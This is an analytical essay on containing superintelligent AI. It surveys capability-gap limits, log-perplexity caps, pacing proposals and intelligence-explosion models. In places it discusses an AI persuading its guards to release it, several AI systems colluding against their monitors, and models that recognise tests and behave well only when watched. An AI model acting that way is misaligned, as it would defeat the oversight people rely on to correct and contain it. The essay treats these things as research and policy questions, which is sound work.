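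Chalmers treats this link between capacities as an open question. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's 1904 report that children who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But machines need not follow that pattern, and the models Riemer and Peter describe clearly don't fully follow it. An explosion in an AI's programming ability might not improve its ability to persuade a guard.

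His partial answer is that G only has to improve the ability to build systems that have H, not H itself. An AI that is brilliant at programming but bad at persuasion might train another that persuades well. If so, its keepers cannot judge the danger by its own abilities alone and have to consider what it could build while contained.

### Nobody knows how to build one

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects on practical grounds. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, September 2026), he wrote that nobody knows how to create machines too capable for people to control, or whether such machines are possible. He thinks that building them, if that is possible, will take many key innovations and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that models will produce these innovations themselves, calling it a trope that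 futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

The age of an idea is not evidence against it. Newport has a better point when he says that talk of self-improvement lets people avoid the technical details. But developers have often trained larger models and obtained new abilities they could not predict, so the lack of a blueprint is weaker evidence here than it would be for a bridge.

Events since September have gone against his forecast. Claude, which produced the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is built on the kind of model Newport has in mind. The Navier–Stokes result and Clark's examples from biology and laboratory work broaden the evidence. In May, even Kapoor and Narayanan, whose newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* rejects talk of superintelligence, saw mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

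None of this shows a machine that is better than the best people at nearly everything, and current methods may still fall short of one. But the results are too varied to dismiss as one narrow trick, and it is now hard to argue that progress of this kind is out of reach.

Newport's advice does not depend on the forecast. He thinks the pursuit of superintelligence makes companies reckless, and he compares OpenAI's July experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He wants laboratories to follow ordinary research safety rules and build useful products, but he doubts they will, so he wants outsiders to intervene. Riemer and Peter likewise blame a failure of security governance and call for guardrails, governance and education. A guardrail around a test environment is a form of containment, so all three want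 better barriers around existing machines even though they reject the imagined level.

### Many services instead of one mind

Vinge had rejected Drexler's plan for confining a superhuman device, and Drexler later came to doubt that there would be a single device to confine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) starts from how people make AI systems. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks, including those involved in developing AI. The technology could then improve recursively through many tools and development teams, without any single agent rewriting itself.

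Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. He gives translation as an example of a service that might become superintelligent and remain safe. If one service develops new services, the collection can eventually do whatever people ask of a general intelligence. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence". Agents with their own goals would be one product among many, and he thinks they would offer no compelling advantage.

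Drexler accepts both an intelligence explosion and superintelligent abilities, and denies only that either requires a single mind. He would restrict the information and resources that reach each system, have systems check one another, and keep people guiding the work, rather than rely on one strong box. He argues that collusion between superintelligent question-answering systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. This matters for Yampolskiy's regress, in which every machine guard needs another guard, because several imperfect guards can watch each other if they do not collude.

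Drexler's model is the most useful of the alternatives for anyone designing a barrier, but it depends on people choosing to build AI as he describes, and he calls it partly prescriptive. He also concedes that his measures reduce the problem of controlling general agents without solving it, and that powerful services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

The Navier–Stokes project only partly fits his account. It divided one bounded task among thousands of systems, as he would have expected. But those systems were agents that could run code and message one another, so limiting what each one may do does not limit what they can do together.

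### Capability and power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence more thoroughly. In a passage of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people worry about power, and that a system does not gain it merely by becoming more capable.

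Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". One reason is that human ability, in their view, is not a fixed biological level, because people think with tools, including AI, and better AI also makes people more capable. Another is that many limits on an AI's power are external, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. On this view, no threshold of capability brings sudden change, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone*.

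They hold that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They are more optimistic about containment than most writers because they do not expect AI to become far more capable than people who use AI.

Their optimism depends partly on a prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction is testable, but even if it comes true it may not be enough, because external limits hold only as long as people maintain them. Yudkowsky won most of his AI-box games with only human powers of persuasion.

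The journalist Derek Thompson calls Kapoor and Narayanan's essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, then asks what follows if it is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 by separating their argument about the economy from their argument about misuse. New technology spreads slowly through the economy, but an attacker does not have to wait for that, so against misuse they rely on resilience, meaning defences distributed across society. They prefer this to trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, which depends on a single chokepoint. A box around one machine is also a chokepoint, so their reasoning favours defences outside the box as well. Resilience suits harms that a society can absorb and learn from, so it would not help with a first failure that nobody survived.

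They admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. They also expect that if the thesis is wrong, all of it will be wrong.

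## The argument for limiting the capability gap instead

Most reasons for expecting a superintelligence to escape depend on how much more capable it is than the people containing it. Engineers can respond by building stronger barriers. Alternatively, people could stop the capability gap from growing until they can show that they would control the next system, so that nobody has to contain one far more capable than they are.

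Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting the capability gap on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new threshold. Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) says the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

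### Aligned but out of control

Altman and Brockman do not think alignment would make such limits unnecessary. They write that even if the AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This sounds odd, because a perfectly aligned AI would do what people want, and people presumably want to keep control.

They may mean that people could never confirm the alignment of a system they don't understand. But the sentence assumes alignment has succeeded, so they probably also value control for its own sake. If an AI set a country's taxes far better than any economist could, for reasons nobody could follow, citizens could still vote on its plans, but they could only decide whether to trust it. Someone who cares only about results might accept that. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's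 control over its future. Their case therefore rests partly on a value judgment, and proof that an AI was benevolent would not fully answer it.

They give no figure for the first limit and don't say who would enforce it. *Governance of superintelligence*, written by OpenAI's leaders in 2023, was more specific. It suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year, with an international body to back the agreement. It also said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI, though the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

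In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) complains that the new principles amount to no limits at all. That is an overstatement if a company can in practice fail the test for moving to the next level, but it is close to right if each company chooses its own limit and judges its own safeguards.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

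Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to compare models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods only make use of the result. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict text and to use the comparison in shared safety standards.

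Developers call this first stage of training pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". One shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing the same for every token in a test text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

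$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

Because the logarithm is natural, $e^{\ell}$ gives an effective number of choices per token. A score of 0.69, for example, means that the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values that Pachocki published, which convert as follows:

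| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Effective choices per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) points out that the test text comes from OpenAI's own software code, which the company kept out of the training data. The figures therefore measure how well the models predict code, and would differ for novels or news articles.

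### A third of a choice

The effective number of choices fell by about a third of a choice, or 14%, between GPT-4 and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics. That seems far too little to explain the difference in what they can do.

Part of the explanation is that small improvements compound. The probability a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens. An improvement of 0.15 per token therefore makes the correct continuation more likely by a factor of

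$$e^{0.15 \times 100} = e^{15} \approx 3.3 \text{ million}$$

over 100 tokens, which is only a few lines of code.

An average also doesn't show where the improvement happened. Many tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket, and a few depend on understanding what the program is for. The average gives the token that fixes a subtle bug the same weight as the bracket. No model can reach zero on real code, because programmers make arbitrary choices that nobody could predict. If the unavoidable error were 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, GPT-4 would have been 0.31 above the minimum and the later model 0.16, so about half of the avoidable error would be gone.

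These explanations make the small numbers less surprising, but they don't establish which abilities come with which score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted this. A company that promised to stop at 0.70 would have an exact limit, but it wouldn't know what its AI would be able to do by then.

The score also measures only the model's side of the gap. A programmer who understands a file perfectly may be bad at assigning probabilities to its next token, so there is no useful human score to compare with the model's. Setting a log-perplexity limit "relative to people" would require separately judging what people can understand and oversee at each level.

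They might have to make that judgment often. In Cotra and Denain's fitted trend, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he is more doubtful about using it to set a limit.

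The companies' figures are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the post, reports that only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Companies could solve the token problem by measuring loss per character on a shared text, as long as nobody trained on it.

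A harder problem is that log-perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers have the model attempt tasks and reward it for good results. Kaplan compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904. On a general index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1, which had far more training in reasoning, scores 142.5. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 with a log-perplexity of about 0.902, while GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) log-perplexity, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap at 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, even though o3 is more capable.

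The same pattern appears over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that log-perplexity hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning at length before answering.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially because a cap would push companies to put more effort into later training.

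That shift is also Kaplan's main safety worry. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for getting results, so the model may learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. A cap on log-perplexity would make reinforcement learning more attractive. The cap might also only delay some of the progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and capability could then jump as soon as the limit rose.

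Kaplan's objections count against a limit based on log-perplexity alone. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements", so they seem to disagree less about limits than about what else to measure. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to the gap that matters for containment, because measuring it directly compares the system with the people containing it and their tools.

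### Gaming the limit

Any published limit gives companies a reason to look for ways around it. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its log-perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. An inspector would notice something so crude, but a company might be able to pass off a subtler version as a design choice.

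Limits on computing power have a different weakness, in that a fixed limit becomes less restrictive every year as developers find ways to get more capability from the same computation. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. A limit set at that number would not have applied to those models.

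In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit the total computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they count doubtful cases as capability work and accept that this will restrict some harmless research. Their definition deliberately leaves companies free to spend the rest of their computing power on safety. Inspectors would need to see how a company divides its computing power, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to disclose.

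### Limiting speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to limit how fast capability grows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

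A fixed wait at each step would greatly slow an intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's illustration, infinitely many doublings in speed fit into four years because each takes half as long as the last. If every step also included a 60-day wait, the total time would no longer converge. After $n$ waits, at least $60n$ days would have passed, so there could be at most about six doublings a year. Even a one-day wait would rule out infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

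Six doublings would still make the computers 64 times faster every year, and the rule does not limit how much more capable each model is than the last. It guarantees people some time with each model, but whether that is enough depends on how much they can learn about it in two or three months.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it restricts very little on its own.

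### A ban, and a wider sense of "containment"

Some politicians prefer a fixed limit to a moving one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill also targets systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. This is sensible, because by the time anyone could prove that a system was superintelligent, somebody would already have built it. But a list of warning signs can easily include systems that already exist. The magazine Reason made that objection in its November article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would prohibit a way of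 building AI regardless of how capable the resulting system is.

Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft chose to lead its superintelligence team, would count all these measures as containment. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* uses the word to mean society's ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use, through laws, treaties and company rules as well as technical barriers. A treaty that stopped everyone from building a superintelligence would be a complete success in this sense, though it would leave nothing to contain in the narrower sense. People who say "containment" is possible may therefore be making a claim about politics rather than about whether a barrier would hold.

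Suleyman still wants to pursue very advanced AI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* describes his aim at Microsoft as "humanist superintelligence", an AI whose advanced abilities developers build explicitly to serve people.

### Rivals who do not sign

A barrier around one machine can work even if nobody else builds a barrier. But a single developer who ignores a limit on the capability gap can create the system that everyone else agreed not to build, and the least careful developer would then have the most capable AI.

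Amodei uses this argument against a complete pause, which he considers infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead. For a slowdown, he wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. These aims are in tension, because cooperation would require China to agree to a common pace, while the restrictions are meant to keep it behind. A six-month lead would cover only three 60-day waits, so the leading companies would soon need an agreement anyway.

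Agreements also need inspection, which is hard because companies measure log-perplexity on private models with private data. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have access like that of employees, could check the figures and look for unreported training, but only at companies that let them in.

### What people would give up

Slower progress would delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. Altman and Brockman also think it is essential to keep building smarter AI.

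Supporters can reply that limiting capability sacrifices less usefulness than strict confinement does. An oracle that may only choose from a list cannot run a laboratory, however clever it is. A less capable AI that people understand well enough to supervise can do far more varied work, so it might be more useful in practice. The limit would still cause a real loss if only a much more capable system could find certain cures. Accepting that loss makes sense only if the extra time substantially reduces the chance of disaster, and nobody has a good estimate of how much it would.

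Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that things will go well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because a slowdown helps only if there is a solution to find in the extra time.

### Who sets the pace?

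Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for limits. They accuse these companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

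An interested party can still be right, and the charge of capture fits some of the proposals better than others. Mandatory audits cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic, but a common ceiling on capability stops the leader first and gives others time to catch up. If a leading company supported only the rules that burden its rivals, that would be good evidence of capture. Anthropic's six-week delay of its own model is some evidence against it, though the sacrifice was small. The suspicion is a good reason to give the decisions to people who do not profit from them, as OpenAI's 2023 proposal for democratic bounds implied.

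Independent regulators would also face the problem of judging whether the safeguards work. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI welcomes outside oversight but argues that pacing alone will not adequately limit the long-term risk. Models are becoming so good at recognising their situation that people are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. A model might then behave well in every test whether or not it was aligned, and further tests would reveal almost nothing new.

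If the researcher is right, developers could not honestly use behavioural tests to meet Altman and Brockman's condition for raising the limit. They would need evidence that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, such as a way to inspect its internal workings or a barrier that would hold even if the model were hostile. Without such evidence, the limit could never rise and would in practice become a ban.

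## Whether AI progress feeds on itself

A mandatory wait between one AI and its successor matters most if each AI speeds up work on the next. If progress is steady, the people containing an AI may have time to test and rebuild their barrier even without a mandatory wait. Good assumed that progress would feed on itself. Whether it does depends on how much a better AI contributes to AI research and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

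### Good's argument in premises

Chalmers rewrote Good's reasoning as three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each holds only if nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. Chalmers used "soon" to mean within decades.

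The step from AI to AI+ requires a method that people can keep improving. People reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to refine that process until it produces geniuses. By contrast, developers can improve how they train a program on data and run the training again.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the intelligence explosion. Like Chalmers's version about programming ability, it works only if gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. His argument doesn't require the thesis to hold forever, since a hundred steps within one family of systems might be enough.

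His evidence for it is thin. He suggested that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. He also pointed to Alan Turing, whose design ability he thought was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet made the difference between a computer and nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high after many rounds. Thorstad added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence does not always mean greater design ability.

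Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thought an intelligence explosion was more likely to fail because people or machines chose not to build the next system.

The proportionality thesis also sets no timescale. Machines that improved by 10% per generation would satisfy it even if each generation took a century.

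### One exponent

To bring in time, let $I$ be the capability of the best AI and suppose that AI does the research. A simple model of its growth is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,r},$$

where $c$ sets the initial speed. The returns parameter, $r$, expresses how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. Each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

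| $r$ | First four doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3 years 4 months |

At $r = 0.5$, AI still helps to improve AI, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. At $r = 1$ the growth is exponential. At $r = 1.5$ the doublings come ever faster, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

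$$12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 2^{-0.5}} \approx 41 \text{ months}.$$

In this model, $r = 1$ is the line between finite and infinite growth, but crossing it changes the time needed to reach any particular level of capability only by degree. A thousandfold gain takes about 14 years at $r = 0.9$ and about seven and a half at $r = 1.1$. That difference is less sharp than people who argue about an intelligence explosion often suggest when they treat $r = 1$ as the line between safety and danger.

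The exponent combines two opposing effects. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models derive it, including work by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. In these models $I$ stands for how efficiently AI uses its computers, so doubling $I$ doubles the amount of AI labour. Doubling the labour less than doubles the output, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and the exponent $\lambda$ (at most 1) captures this. Ideas also get harder to find as $I$ rises, at a rate that $\beta$ captures. With a fixed stock of computers,

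$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

So growth keeps accelerating if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. For example, $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$ give $r = 1.5$.

Ord notes that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. A company could end up with a billion competent digital researchers, none of them cleverer than the first. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

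### Why nothing becomes infinite

At $r = 1.5$, the eighteenth doubling would take about a day and the twenty-seventh about an hour. Nobody can design, train and test a new AI in an hour, so the model must stop being accurate well before month 41. As far as Ord can tell, nobody working on these models expects a real infinity.

The equation goes wrong because it assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a better AI has to exist before it can do better research. Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time", and shows that growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

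Whether AI capability could pass every limit in a finite time depends more on how quickly generations shorten than on how much each one adds. In Chalmers's illustration, each generation adds the same modest amount of capability but takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations then fit into a finite time, and capability passes every limit. If generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit. Only finitely many generations then happen before any given date, so capability stays finite even if each one multiplies it enormously.

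Each generation of improvement takes some minimum time. New chipmaking machinery takes decades to develop, and better pretraining methods take months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting them to run out quickly. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI took over the work, settle into much faster exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. It could level off because of the laws of physics, the limits of silicon chips or a lack of training data, possibly far below the highest possible intelligence.

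These limits rule out the infinite case, but we can't infer much from them about how far an AI could get first. Ten doublings would be a finite increase, and at $r = 1.5$ the tenth would still take more than two weeks.

### Testing a barrier while the prisoner improves

Suppose the people containing an AI system need six months to re-test its containment, and want to finish before the system's capability doubles again. If $r = 1.5$ and the first doubling takes 12 months, the third takes exactly six, so they finish just in time. The fourth takes 4.2 months, which is too short to finish the tests.

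After that, the system improves by a larger factor during each test. During a test that begins in month 26, its capability rises from eight times its starting level to 23 times. During a second test begun immediately afterward, it rises to about 270 times. At $r = 1$, by contrast, the system becomes only 1.4 times as capable during every test, and at $r = 0.5$ the keepers gain time with each doubling.

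The keepers could use AI to speed up the tests, but they would then have to trust that AI. They could also refuse to train a successor until each test was finished, if everyone else accepted the same delay.

Fast growth also widens the capability gap if the keepers' own tools lag behind. Suppose the keepers need a year to establish that a system is trustworthy, so they guard the newest AI with one that is a year old. At $r = 1$, the newest AI is always twice as capable as the older one. At $r = 1.5$, it is twice as capable after a year, but 34 times as capable by month 38.

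The arguments against containment therefore depend on growth to different degrees. Arguments about warning time assume fast growth, so MIRI's case is much weaker if people have several years with near-human systems. Vinge's prisoner could talk its way out of the house whether it took a year or two centuries to build, as long as it ended up much more capable than its guards. The computability theorem holds regardless of how fast AI improves or how capable it is compared with its guards. The limit on what an oracle can do with twenty yes-or-no answers is also the same at every rate of growth.

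Slow growth is still good news for anyone worried about the gap, because people and their institutions would have time to improve too, though they might not.

### Harder ideas against more researchers

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI progress would feed on itself on a shared blog in 2008, before any of the measurements were made. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed this as a question about investment, asking how much more ability a mind gains when it puts its existing ability into improving itself. He took human evolution as evidence that the returns can be high, because fairly modest changes to the primate brain over a few million years led to enormous differences in ability.

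Hanson expected progress to be less sudden and less concentrated in one place. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements that people make in many places and then trade or copy, so it would be very hard for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. If he is right, the economy as a whole might grow much faster, but the gap between the best AI and the rest would be small, and the best AI's keepers could get others nearly as good.

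Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort by the end. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

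This is true, but the figures for chips don't support his conclusion as well as they seem to. Chips went through between 21 and 22 doublings in forty-three years, a roughly three-million-fold gain. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the amount of work they could do would have grown by about as much, far more than the eighteenfold increase needed to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

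Programs cannot design chips by thinking alone, and semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars and take years to build. Thorstad points out that such bottlenecks limit the overall speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process gets only ten times faster. That may well prevent an explosion, but it should not much reassure people who guard an AI. As Ord notes, a steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of ordinary progress every year.

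Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. But for chess and Go, this result depends on how performance is measured. Players' ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds, and Ord doubts that either description is the correct one. This objection doesn't obviously apply to the weather or oil examples.

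Bostrom's book has a more explicit model, in which progress equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement. He assumes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that difficulty falls in inverse proportion to it, which makes $r$ equal to 2 once the AI does most of the work. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18. Bostrom inferred the falling difficulty from Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, by assuming that the effort behind it had been roughly constant, but Thorstad is clearly right that the effort had not been constant.

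The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks requires sustained explosive growth until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and he asks for correspondingly strong evidence. He recalls a model from 1960 that fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. But he accepts that falling productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore stronger against AI++ than against AI+, and an AI+ might be able to escape a badly built container.

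The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion from more recent data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. At a fifth of the necessary strength, a gain of 100 would lead to a further 20, then 4, then less than 1, for a total of 125. AI would progress somewhat faster, but the effect would fade unless people kept adding money, computers and staff. Naam argues that even keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and may already require better AI.

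Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he says he could be wrong and asks for better data. He also wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration, though outside investigators reported a sign of it less than six weeks later.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

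METR's main estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

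Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason this time. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though people at Anthropic told the investigators they saw "signs of life" there.

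Outsiders can see roughly how much faster the scores are rising, but they cannot check the most important part, how much of the speedup is due to AI, and have to take METR's word for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it.

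Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

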